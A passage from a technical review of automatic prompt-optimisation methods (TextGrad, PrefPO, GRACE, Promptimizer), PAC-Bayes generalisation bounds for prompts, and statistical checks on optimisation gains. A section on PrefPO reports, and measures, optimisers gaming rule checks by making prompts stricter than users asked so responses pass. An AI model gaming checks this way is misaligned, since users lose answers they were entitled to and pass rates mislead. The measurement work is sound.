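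Many of the optimised prompts did worse than a fixed prompt that asked the model to think step by step. TextGrad scored lower than this prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations. REVOLVE, which extends TextGrad by tracking how responses change between rounds, scored lower in 12, and TextReg in two. TextGrad trailed by less than one point in six of its 14 cases, but by about ten points in four.

The next table follows the puzzle prompts over 12 rounds. Accuracy is for seven-object puzzles, averaged over two of the models.

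| Method | Tokens at start | Tokens at end | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 41 | 351 | 42.0% | 39.8% |
| REVOLVE | 41 | 131 | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| TextReg | 41 | 160 | 42.0% | 47.0% |

On new three-object puzzles like those in the training set, TextGrad's prompts were about two points more accurate than TextReg's. An engineer who tested only on such puzzles would therefore have chosen TextGrad's prompts, which did worse on harder puzzles.

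Length doesn't fully explain these results, since REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's but less accurate. Fu and colleagues also added a length penalty to TextGrad, which raised its average accuracy on the harder puzzles from 53.3% to 55.5%, compared with 60.2% for TextReg. A length penalty, like a separate length objective, treats broad and narrow rules of the same length alike.

Extra computation explains more of the gap. TextReg calls the optimiser model 174 times per search, and TextGrad calls it 84 times. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad use 180 calls, by writing eight candidates per round and choosing the best, it reached 57.9%, which was 2.3 points behind TextReg. Extra calls alone could therefore close about two-thirds of the gap. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, TextReg led ordinary TextGrad by only one to two points. Filtering out narrow rules seems to help, but by much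 less than the headline figure of 11.8 points.

### PrefPO's pairwise loop

PrefPO, the method from Singhal and colleagues that combines preferences with written feedback, limits prompt growth less directly. It starts with a pool of two prompts. If the user supplies only one, a language model writes a variant of it. Each round then has three steps:

1. PrefPO picks two prompts from the pool at random and runs the task model with each.
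2. An LLM judge compares the outputs against written criteria, picks the better set and explains its choice. It doesn't see the prompts, so their wording can't sway it.
3. The optimiser model rewrites the losing prompt using this explanation, and PrefPO adds the new prompt to the pool.

After 15 rounds, PrefPO returns the prompt with the best validation score. If there are no labels, it returns the first prompt that meets the task's success criterion.

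With labels, PrefPO averaged 87.5% accuracy on nine reasoning tasks, about the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%) and slightly better than TextGrad (85.0%). Without labels, it averaged 83.9%. Nearly all of the drop came from the tasks on ambiguous pronouns (down 14.1 points), geometric shapes (down 10.8) and film recommendations (down 8.5).

The tests of prompt quality used a different benchmark, IFEval-Hard, which has 148 requests with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o broke a rule at least once in 20 attempts at each request. The search optimised each request separately, and a prompt passed only if all 20 responses followed every rule. Singhal and colleagues also tested a version of PrefPO that told the optimiser model to make minimal changes.

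| | Passed | Length compared with original | Quality rating out of 6 | Flagged for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | – | 1 | 5.50 | 12.8% |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 14.7 times | 2.76 | 86% |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 4.7 times | 5.16 | 37% |
| PrefPO with minimal changes | 75.7% | 2.2 times | 5.26 | 31% |

One request was for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a set phrase. TextGrad turned it into a prompt of 4,002 characters. The prompt bans apostrophes and requires the model to write "cafe" without an accent and confirm that the character code of the final question mark is 63. PrefPO's prompt had 350 characters and the minimal-change version had 302. All three prompts passed every time, so TextGrad's extra length made no measurable difference on this request.

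The minimal-change rule more than halved the growth in prompt length compared with ordinary PrefPO, but ten fewer requests passed, a drop of 6.7 points. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. The rule lowered the share of prompts flagged for gaming by only six points.

### What the judges counted as gaming

Gaming here means making a prompt stricter than the user's request so that responses are more likely to pass. One request was for at least 50 sentences, but TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts banned words that the user had allowed. The responses pass the check, but the user gets a narrower range of answers than the request allowed, and the pass rate doesn't measure this loss.

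An LLM judge decided which prompts to flag, by majority vote over three attempts. Its definition was so broad that nearly any unnecessary restriction on format counted, including a person's request for 65 sentences just to be safe. It flagged 12.8% of the original requests, including one that asked for startup ideas for developing regions and wanted the response in English. No human checked its decisions. The gap between TextGrad and PrefPO is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates aren't reliable.

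The quality rating combines readability, how well the prompt specifies the task, and how easy it would be to fix. An LLM judge produced the ratings in the table. Sixteen researchers and engineers also rated prompts for ten of the requests, without knowing which method had written them. They gave PrefPO's prompts an average of 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60. However, they hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters also worked at Distyl AI, which developed PrefPO. The length figures are much stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's judgement.

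Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO's prompts stay cleaner because comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one, which may lead to more cautious edits. They also point out that PrefPO rewrites only the losing prompt, so changes accumulate more slowly than in methods that keep revising a single prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately.

### Compressing the prompt when progress stops

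Another approach lets the prompt grow and then shortens it. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called GRACE. In each round, the optimiser model receives three training examples that the task model got right and three that it got wrong, and must fix the errors while keeping whatever made the successes work. GRACE accepts the new prompt only if it improves the validation score. After five rejections in a row, the optimiser model compresses the prompt by merging repeated instructions and replacing specific ones with general ones. The search then continues from the compressed prompt.

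One of the tasks was CB, in which the model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. These are some of the steps in one search:

| Step | Change to the prompt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 89.3 | – |
| 3 | Asks for both explicit statements and implications | 94.6 | Accepted |
| 4 | Adds details about conditionals, pronouns and opinions | 92.9 | Rejected |
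| 5 | Adds different details about the same things | 91.1 | Rejected |
| 9 | Cuts most of the detail | 94.6 | Compressed |
| 13 | Adds a short mention of beliefs, hypotheticals and conditionals | 96.4 | Accepted |

The compressed prompt scored the same as the longer one, so the deleted detail had not been helping on these examples. The evidence for the later improvement is thin. All the scores in the table are consistent with a set of 56 examples. If that is the size, the increase from 94.6 to 96.4 is one more correct answer.

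Shi and colleagues tested the parts of GRACE separately on TREC, a question-classification task. Without compression, the score rose early and then stalled. Showing the optimiser model one success and five failures also led to an early stall, while showing it five successes and one failure slowed progress. The full GRACE method reached 94.2% for \$2.80, compared with 90.6% for \$3.60 with APO, Pryzant and colleagues' method.

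On five harder reasoning tasks, GRACE averaged 94.1% and the best rival method averaged 89.4%. Shi and colleagues ran several of the prompts that scored best on validation on the test set and reported the highest result, so these figures are probably somewhat too high for every method, and the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores themselves.

### Letting the user choose the edit

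All of these methods have a language model decide whether a rule is too narrow, but the person who wants the rule can often judge this better. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) presents a tool for people who want to filter social-media comments. Each prompt has a general description, a list of what to catch, a list of what to leave alone, and four examples.

When the filter makes mistakes, a language model explains each one, and the tool groups similar explanations together. The user can pick a group, or a single mistake that seems important, and say what the filter should have done. The model then suggests edits, each limited to adding or changing one item in the two lists. The user sees how many mistakes each edit would fix or cause, and chooses an edit.

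Sixteen social-media users, mostly graduate students, compared this process with an automatic search using Pryzant and colleagues' method. Both started from the same filter and ran for three rounds. Accuracy on 100 comments that each user had labelled averaged 63.8% with Promptimizer and 63.0% with the automatic search. The users found Promptimizer's edits easier to understand, and all 16 preferred it, although they said it took considerable mental effort.

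Limiting edits to one item at a time therefore did not clearly reduce accuracy in this small study. It is less certain that the limit made the prompts easier to understand, because Promptimizer also gave users a tidier layout and a say in every change, and the study didn't separate these effects. Users also rated its filters as more accurate, although they weren't. Wang and colleagues suggest this may partly reflect the effort users had put in. Before the three rounds of edits, when the prompts were still short, users found both kinds about equally easy to understand.

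In a three-week trial, ten YouTube creators made 41 filters with a version of the tool. Six were interested in continuing to use it. Even with the limits on editing, one creator complained that some descriptions had become wordy and wanted the key parts highlighted.

### A practical order of work

An engineer can start by limiting edits during the search. Allowing only one added or changed rule per round may work better than asking for "minimal changes". The one-rule limit did not measurably reduce performance in Promptimizer, while the general request may have lowered PrefPO's score by several points, though the tasks were very different. The search should also keep an edit only if it improves the validation score, as in GRACE.

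The next step is to remove the winning prompt's rules one at a time, running the validation set after each removal. If the score holds, the rule stays out and the engineer tests the next removal on the shortened prompt. If each rule were instead tested separately against the full prompt, two overlapping rules could both look useless, even though removing both would lower the score.

A rule can matter even if deleting it leaves the validation score unchanged. If a rule matters for 1% of inputs, there is a 60% chance that a random set of 50 validation examples contains none of them. Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026) met this problem in *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, when they used GEPA to shorten the prompts of an agent that helps merchants at the delivery company DoorDash. Their search gives a prompt a score of zero if it violates a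 mandatory rule, because otherwise the search could favour prompts that omit rules few test cases use.

One candidate deleted the instructions on when to include a store's ID number. The first check caught this, but a later candidate inherited the deletion and passed the same check because that round's test cases didn't need the rule. Vashisht and colleagues also have a separate judge search the whole prompt for the text of each mandatory rule. Anyone who shortens a prompt by hand can do the same with a checklist, and write a few test cases for each rare but important rule.

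With these safeguards, the DoorDash search shortened a 36,336-token set of prompts by 3.5% to 7.6%, depending on the model, with no measurable loss on 196 held-out tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score rose by 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reductions in length are small, perhaps because people had already specified most of what the agent needed to do.

After the last removal, the engineer should re-test the prompt on examples that weren't used in the search or the shortening, including some harder than the training examples. The three-object puzzles show why testing only on examples similar to the training ones isn't enough.

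Finally, someone who knows the task should read the whole prompt. They can look for names or details that came from a training example, limits stricter than anyone asked for, rules that contradict each other, and instructions that exploit the score. Shortening the prompt first makes all of these easier to spot. The reader can also recognise an odd-looking rule as a real convention, such as filing broken goods under "product", and restore it if an earlier step removed it.

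## Using likelihood under a language model to limit overfitting

A careful reader can remove a rule that fits only the training examples after it enters the prompt, but a penalty on improbable text makes the search less likely to accept such a rule. Statistical theory explains why and gives an upper bound on the chosen prompt's error on new inputs.

Overfitting can be severe when examples are few. In *BayesPO* (2026), a search scored its prompts on six examples. On the Membership task, test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. The new prompt contained a very specific length limit, which probably suited only those six examples. On a task about finding the second letter of a word, the same method raised accuracy from 10% to 63%. The training objective improved on both tasks, so it didn't distinguish the failure from the success. In *MAGE*, a GEPA search overfitted its 30 training examples, and its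 final prompts scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt.

### Why a large search overfits

Suppose someone writes a single prompt and then measures its error on $n$ examples drawn at random from the inputs it will face. Let $r$ be the measured error and $R$ the true error over all such inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that $R$ exceeds $r$ by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$.

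A search chooses among $N$ prompts, so the chance that at least one of them looks this much better than it is can be up to $N$ times as large. If we want to keep that chance below $\delta$, we have to allow a wider margin:

$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the bound holds for all $N$ prompts at once, including the one the search picks. With 100 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 12 percentage points for one prompt, 17 for 20 prompts, and 53 for all $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token prompts.

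Although no search tries that many prompts, the formula has to count every prompt the search could have reached, because the examples influence which ones it tries. The margin is a worst case, and actual overfitting is usually much smaller.

### Why probable prompts are safer

This formula divides the permitted risk $\delta$ equally among the prompts. Unequal shares are just as valid, provided that somebody fixes them before looking at the examples and that they add up to no more than 1. If prompt $p$ gets the share $P(p)$, its margin becomes

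$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(p)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A language model is convenient for setting the shares because it assigns a probability to every string. Gibberish then gets larger margins than natural prompts.

Probable prompts are less likely to overfit because there are few of them. At most 1,000 prompts can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, which leaves few chances for one of them to score well on the training data by luck. The argument doesn't assume that natural wording works better. A probable prompt may be useless, but then it will probably score poorly in training.

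### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this argument. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over prompts that doesn't depend on the training examples. The search returns a second distribution, the posterior, which may depend on them. With high probability, the posterior's average true error is no more than its average training error plus a margin. The margin grows as the posterior moves away from the prior, and shrinks as the number of examples rises. For a prior $P$ and a posterior $Q$, one version is

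$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[R(p)] \le \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[r(p)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n - 1}}$$

The complexity term is the KL divergence, the same measure that Melamed and colleagues used to compare prompts with their evil twins:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_p Q(p) \ln \frac{Q(p)}{P(p)}$$

A prompt search normally returns one prompt, $\hat{p}$. The posterior therefore gives $\hat{p}$ a probability of 1 and every other prompt 0, so all the terms of the sum vanish except one:

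$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = 1 \times \ln \frac{1}{P(\hat{p})} = -\ln P(\hat{p})$$

If the prior is a language model, the complexity term is the prompt's negative log-likelihood under that model. FluentPrompt also penalises this quantity, but does so to keep prompts readable.

The bound uses the total log-likelihood, whereas perplexity averages it per token. A long prompt in perfect English can therefore have low perplexity and still be complex, because nearly every token adds to the total.

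### Bounds for image classifiers

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied this bound to prompts for CLIP. CLIP has one neural network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, a program compares its vector with those of class prompts, such as "This is a dog" and "This is a cat", and chooses the best match.

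The greedy search is meant to imitate an overeager engineer who tries every possible word. It starts with an empty prompt for each class. It goes through the classes in random order, tries each of CLIP's 49,408 tokens as the next token of that class's prompt, and keeps the one that gives the lowest training error. It repeats this until the prompts reach a set length of up to ten tokens.

A regularised version also rewards tokens that a language model, LLaMA-7B, considers likely. It chooses the token $v$ that maximises

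$$-r(\text{prompts with } v \text{ added}) + \beta \ln P(v \mid \text{prompt so far})$$

With $\beta = 0.002$, for example, a token whose log-likelihood is 5 nats lower than another candidate's must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point more to be chosen. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photos of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, this version had similar accuracy to plain greedy search but gave tighter bounds.

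The next table gives the results with the larger of two CLIP models. The counting bound treats all strings as equally likely, and the likelihood bound uses LLaMA-7B as the prior. Both hold with 99% confidence.

| Dataset | Prompts | Training error | Test error | Counting bound | Likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Greedy search | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Greedy search | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
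| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Handwritten | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The ImageNet bound of about 32% is only roughly six points above the test error, while comparable bounds for networks whose weights are trained on ImageNet were 93% or higher. But the 32% bound is for handwritten prompts, so it doesn't show how well a search would generalise on ImageNet. The evidence about searches comes from the smaller datasets, where the likelihood bound was also much tighter than the counting bound.

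Greedy search had trouble fitting noise when Akinwande and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones and searched for five-token prompts. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, which suggests that the prompts couldn't memorise the wrong labels, whereas ordinary neural networks easily can.

These bounds assume that CLIP's image network was not trained on the images used in the search. If it was, those images have already influenced the classifier in a way that the prompt's likelihood doesn't measure. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has not disclosed CLIP's training data.

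Akinwande and colleagues found that a penalty using LLaMA-7B as the prior did not make the prompts much more coherent. They also ran a search restricted to English words, which produced the prompt "froggery phthalid auhuhu rippit hideousness" for frogs. The prompts from that search had a test error of only 3.3% on CIFAR-10.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures a prompt's complexity by its length alone. It proves upper and lower bounds on how many examples a search needs for its results to generalise, both roughly proportional to prompt length. Yu, Liu and colleagues describe this as the first generalisation result for prompts, as far as they know, but Akinwande and colleagues' bounds came three years earlier. By this standard, the 12,000-token prompt in *SAGE* would need something like 12,000 examples. A likelihood bound can require fewer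 examples for a prompt like that, because the later rules in a long, repetitive list are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

### Bounds from a small number of examples

The likelihood bounds become much weaker when examples are scarce. With 20 images per class, the CIFAR-10 bound rose to 63.4%, while the test error was 13.8%. Akinwande and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier on CLIP's image vectors using the same images. Its bound was 259%, which guarantees nothing, since error can't exceed 100%, yet its test error was 3.8%. A bound limits how high the error can be but doesn't predict it, so a method with a lower bound can still perform worse on test data.

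Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get useful bounds from a few dozen to a few hundred examples by improving the prior. They gave the language model a short description of the task before it assigned probabilities. For example, adding a note that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow raised the log-likelihood of "Does this input contain hate speech?" from −39.6 to −26.9.

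They tested this on ETHOS, a public set of online comments with hate-speech labels, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The search was APO, the critique-based method of Pryzant and colleagues, but it selected prompts by their error bound instead of their accuracy. The bound was a different PAC-Bayes formula, which is tighter when the training error is low:

$$R \le r + \sqrt{2rc} + 2c, \qquad c = \frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

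With the informative note as the prior, the search returned "Is this hate speech?" When the search optimised only for accuracy, it returned a 30-word question about intent to cause harm, which lists race, religion and other characteristics. The next table shows the calculation of the bound for both prompts with 160 examples and 90% confidence.

| | "Is this hate speech?" | 30-word question |
|---|---|---|
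| Log-likelihood | −17.4 | −83.3 |
| Training error $r$ | 0.131 | 0.087 |
| $c$ | 0.143 | 0.555 |
| $\sqrt{2rc}$ | 0.194 | 0.311 |
| Bound with $2c$, as printed | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| Bound with $c$ instead | 0.468 | 0.953 |
| Test error | 0.112 | 0.141 |

Madras and colleagues report bounds of 0.468 and 0.953, so they must have calculated them with $c$ as the last term, not the $2c$ in their printed formula. The other four bounds they adjusted to 160 examples fit the same pattern. The difference matters because the printed formula gives a bound of 0.61 for the best prompt, which is above the 0.5 error of random guessing on a yes-or-no task.

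The reported values are nevertheless valid for a fixed sample of 160, because the version with $c$ follows from a sharper PAC-Bayes inequality:

$$r \ln \frac{r}{R} + (1 - r) \ln \frac{1 - r}{1 - R} \le c$$

Solving this directly for the largest possible $R$ gives even lower bounds, of about 0.37 for the short prompt and 0.585 for the long one. The short prompt has the lower bound in every version. The paper tests five prompts, one of them with two priors, and the six resulting bounds keep the same order whether the last term is $c$ or $2c$. The paper's main claim, that an informative prior can produce a meaningful bound from little data, therefore still holds.

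These numbers should also be treated with caution because APO tests promising prompts on more examples, while the formula assumes a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. The long prompt's unadjusted bound of 1.63 is consistent with a test on only 80 examples, and its measured error might have changed with 80 more.

It is less clear whether the penalty improved the prompts. The short prompt's test error was about three points lower than the long one's, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. A search that used the same bound without the informative note reached a test error of 14.9%, compared with 14.5% for the handwritten prompt. The lowest test error, 10.4%, came from a prior that Madras and colleagues optimised using prompts from an earlier search on the task. They don't say whether that search used separate examples. If it didn't, the bound for that prompt isn't valid, because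 the prior has to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound.

Testing on fresh examples gives a much stronger guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. If the short prompt had made 21 errors on 160 examples not used in the search, its true error would be below about 17% with 90% confidence. The bound needs no held-out examples, but for anyone who can spare some, likelihood is more useful as a penalty during the search than as the basis for a guarantee afterwards.

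### When the penalty favours the wrong prompt

Likelihood measures how expected a text is, not whether it is true. In the complaints example, "If a parcel is late, choose delivery" is about as probable as "If a parcel is late, choose billing", and only the labelled complaints show which rule the staff follow. The penalty also does not measure whether a phrase is useful, so it is very small for an empty but common one such as "Read the complaint carefully".

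Useful details, however, often add a large penalty. The long hate-speech prompt is more predictable per word than the short one, at 2.8 nats compared with 4.4, but its total penalty is nearly five times as large because the added detail makes it much longer. Whether the detail justifies the larger penalty depends on the number of examples.

Suppose the shop's starting prompt has a log-likelihood of −20 and a training error of 30%. Adding the staff's filing rules lowers the log-likelihood to −60 and the error to 16%. The next table applies the simple margin from earlier in this section at 95% confidence.

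| Training examples | Bound without the rules | Bound with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 29% |

With 200 examples, a search that minimised the bound would reject rules that nearly halve the training error, but with 2,000 it would accept them. The engineer could reduce the problem by giving the language model the shop's filing manual before it scores the prompts. The model would then assign much higher probability to the staff's conventions, and the bound would remain valid as long as nobody had used the 200 complaints to write the manual.

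The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source as the training examples. It would not cover a harder version of the task, where Fu and colleagues found that some optimised prompts did worse.

### Does low perplexity predict a good prompt?

The PAC-Bayes argument bounds the gap between a prompt's training error and its true error. Some researchers have made a separate and stronger claim that prompts with low perplexity perform better. If this is true, people could choose good prompts without labelled examples.

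In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues proposed that a model does best with prompts that resemble its training text. They wrote a few prompts for each task and used other models to paraphrase them, producing roughly 100 per task. They then compared each prompt's performance with the perplexity of the prompt and input together, averaged over 1,000 inputs.

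The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was strongest on AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic. It was −0.77 for OPT 175B, a language model from 2022. On this task, the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" scored 40.9%, while "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" scored 71.2%. Most of the other correlations were also negative, but some were close to zero. On film reviews, OPT 175B tended to do slightly better with less expected prompts.

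Gonen and colleagues then compared the three lowest-perplexity prompts with the handwritten ones. The low-perplexity prompts' average accuracy was 1.8 points higher with OPT 175B and 2.3 points higher with Bloom, another large model. Results on individual tasks ranged from a gain of 10.2 points to a loss of 12.5. Much of the average gain came from one set of news headlines, and without it the gain with OPT would have been only 0.3 points.

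Later studies mostly failed to confirm the pattern. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested five models on six datasets, using 550 prompts they had written to vary systematically in grammar and vocabulary, and found no consistent relationship between perplexity and accuracy. With LLaMA 30B, prompts with higher perplexity tended to do better on most datasets. Rare words also sometimes helped. When OPT-IML 30B classified IMDB film reviews, its accuracy averaged 92.9% with prompts that called the text an "appraisal" and 88.8% with prompts that called it a "review", although "review" is the usual word and the model's training had included instructions for this dataset.

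Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, tested perplexity as a way to choose among 100 prompts on each of 13 datasets. On average, the prompt with the lowest perplexity did no better than the average prompt. They suggest that the format may explain the difference from the earlier study by Gonen and colleagues, which always put the input before the instruction in classification tasks, while these prompts could have the input anywhere.

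Yang and colleagues got better results by using the model's answers, choosing prompts that led it to answer individual inputs confidently while using all the possible labels about equally often. Their best such method, which can pick a different prompt for each input, reached 95% of the best single prompt's score without using the correct labels. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that effective prompts balance the model's answers, though favouring balance can mislead when one label really is much more common than the others.

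The prediction also fails for ordinary requests to chatbots. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, made ten paraphrases of each request in a standard test set and checked each by hand. For Llama models, the correlation between perplexity and the quality of the answer was weak or absent for about 45% of requests. Positive and negative correlations were about equally common. The models couldn't reliably identify the better wording either. When shown the best and worst versions of a request, the most successful model picked the best one 59% of the time.

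One later paper, *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024), does support the original claim, reporting strong negative correlations between perplexity and accuracy on most of its tasks. The exception is AG News, which had the strongest result in the original study. The paper suggests that precise wording matters more there than on tasks with only two labels. Perplexity is a poor basis for choosing a prompt because its relationship with accuracy changes this much between studies of the same task. Low perplexity may still help someone with no labels decide which prompts to try first, but even a small labelled set is a better guide.

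## Testing whether the improvement is real

An engineer with a winning prompt can test it against the starting prompt in this order:

1. Run both prompts on an untouched test set, which nobody has used in the search or in any decision along the way.
2. Repeat the whole search at least three times with different random seeds, and test each winner.
3. Run an out-of-distribution test, for example on new topics, harder cases or next month's complaints.
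4. Compare the answers item by item to see which ones the new prompt fixed and which it broke.
5. Score a sample of outputs in a second, independent way, using a person, a program or an unrelated model.
6. Read the prompt.

A test set loses its value once the optimiser model sees it. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, showed this with 64 questions about whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay. When they held the questions back, the search raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4%. When they also used the questions as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%.

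### How luck inflates the best score

As in the earlier complaints example, if 20 prompts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the best one can score about 90% on 50 examples by luck alone. Each prompt's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50}$, or 5.7 percentage points. The next table gives the expected best score for other numbers of prompts and examples, assuming the same 80% accuracy.

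| Examples per prompt | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| 500 | 82% | 83% | 84% |

Shared errors reduce the inflation because they raise or lower all the scores together. If the prompts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 prompts would score about 87% instead of 90%.

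Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the gain that luck alone would produce:

$$\text{gain from luck} \approx \frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of prompts, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the new and old prompts' scores. The formula tends to overestimate the inflation. A similar calculation for the 20 complaint prompts gives 14 points instead of 10.

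So they also ran a simulation. They took the real differences between two prompts, shifted them to average zero, and flipped their signs at random. They kept the best of $k$ such results and repeated this 20,000 times. The next table compares the simulated gains with real ones on DeepSeek V4 Flash. SkillOpt makes small edits to a document of instructions. All gains are in points, and GEPA's come from a combined score that also counts formatting.

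| Search | Prompts compared | Validation gain | Median gain from luck | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Only GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was larger than luck would usually produce, and only that gain clearly held up on the test set. The two gains of 6.0 points also show why the number of prompts tried matters, since a gain of that size is fairly strong evidence after three attempts and almost none after 20.

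A large validation gain can disappear on the test set. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on HotpotQA validation examples during the search but lost 3.2 points on the test set. Its starting instructions scored 62.0 on the validation examples, while the plain starting prompt scored 82.2 on the test set. Much of the gain may therefore have been recovery from an unusually low starting score.

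### A research agent on unfamiliar topics

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) combined repeated prompt searches with a large test set on new topics. They used GEPA to rewrite the two system prompts of an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. A report with a wrong answer scores 0. Otherwise, its score depends on whether the links work, the cited pages are relevant and support the claims, and the citations are numbered properly. LLM judges make several of these decisions.

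The search used 24 training and 24 validation questions. The test set had 500 questions on 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other two sets. On these questions, the starting prompts scored 0.702 out of 1.

| Search | Validation gain | Test gain | Questions improved | Questions worsened | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 287 | 147 | 66 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 348 | 113 | 39 |
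| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 309 | 145 | 46 |

All three gains on the test set are too large for chance to explain easily, so the improvement is real. But the validation gains were 1.3 to 2.6 times as large as the test gains.

The improvement could come from memorisation, since nearly half the words in the first search's winning prompts were training questions copied out with their answers and sources. Lumer and colleagues tested this by running the prompts on those 24 training questions again. The score rose by only 0.090, about as much as on new topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 0.92, so the copied answers apparently had no effect other than making the prompts longer.

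Luck in choosing the winner better explains the gap between validation and test gains. The change in score varied across questions with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.065. The first search produced six candidates. If they were all equally good, the luckiest would look about 0.08 better than it is. The gap averaged 0.106 over the three searches, so luck could account for most of it.

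The useful part of the prompts was a few general rules, such as putting the answer first, attaching each citation to a single claim, and checking that the page supports that claim. On 100 test questions, the winning prompts gained 0.083, and a version without the copied answers gained 0.047. The second gain is too uncertain to rule out zero, so it is unclear how much of the improvement writing the rules by hand, without the search, would achieve.

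Detailed feedback seems to have helped the optimiser model find these rules. The test score rose by an average of 0.075 when the model received comments on each part of the score, but fell by an average of 0.021 when it received only a single number. Each average comes from only two searches.

The rule about putting the answer first also caused many of the worst failures. The agent sometimes committed to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged, which could drop the score for that question from about 0.9 to 0. In a sample of 200 questions, the new prompts fixed 12 answers and broke 6.

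### Which answers changed

In the complaints example, the starting prompt sorted 71 of the 100 test complaints correctly and the winning prompt sorted 84. The winning prompt might have corrected 15 of the starting prompt's mistakes and made two new ones, or corrected 25 and made 12 new ones. Accuracy rises by 13 points in both cases, but the shop's staff would notice many more new mistakes in the second.

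Mitra and Mahmud count the fixed items $R$ and the broken items $G$. The net change is $R - G$, and the total number of changed outcomes, which they call churn, is $R + G$. The same counts give a significance test, McNemar's exact test. If the two prompts are equally good, each changed item is as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{\min(R, G)} \binom{R+G}{i} \frac{1}{2^{R+G}}$$

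with a maximum of 1. For 15 fixes and two breaks, $p$ is 0.002, and for 25 fixes and 12 breaks it is 0.047. The same gain is therefore weaker evidence when more answers change.

They tracked these changes in nine combinations of model and task. In five of them, churn was at least five times the net change. The next table shows some of the results, with $p$ calculated from the counts.

| Task | Model | Test items | Fixed | Broken | Net change | $p$ |
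|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 1.00 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 0.34 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 0.01 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 0.002 |

On the hearsay questions, the new prompts changed about a third of GPT-4o-mini's outcomes but left its accuracy almost unchanged. Across 17 edited prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set.

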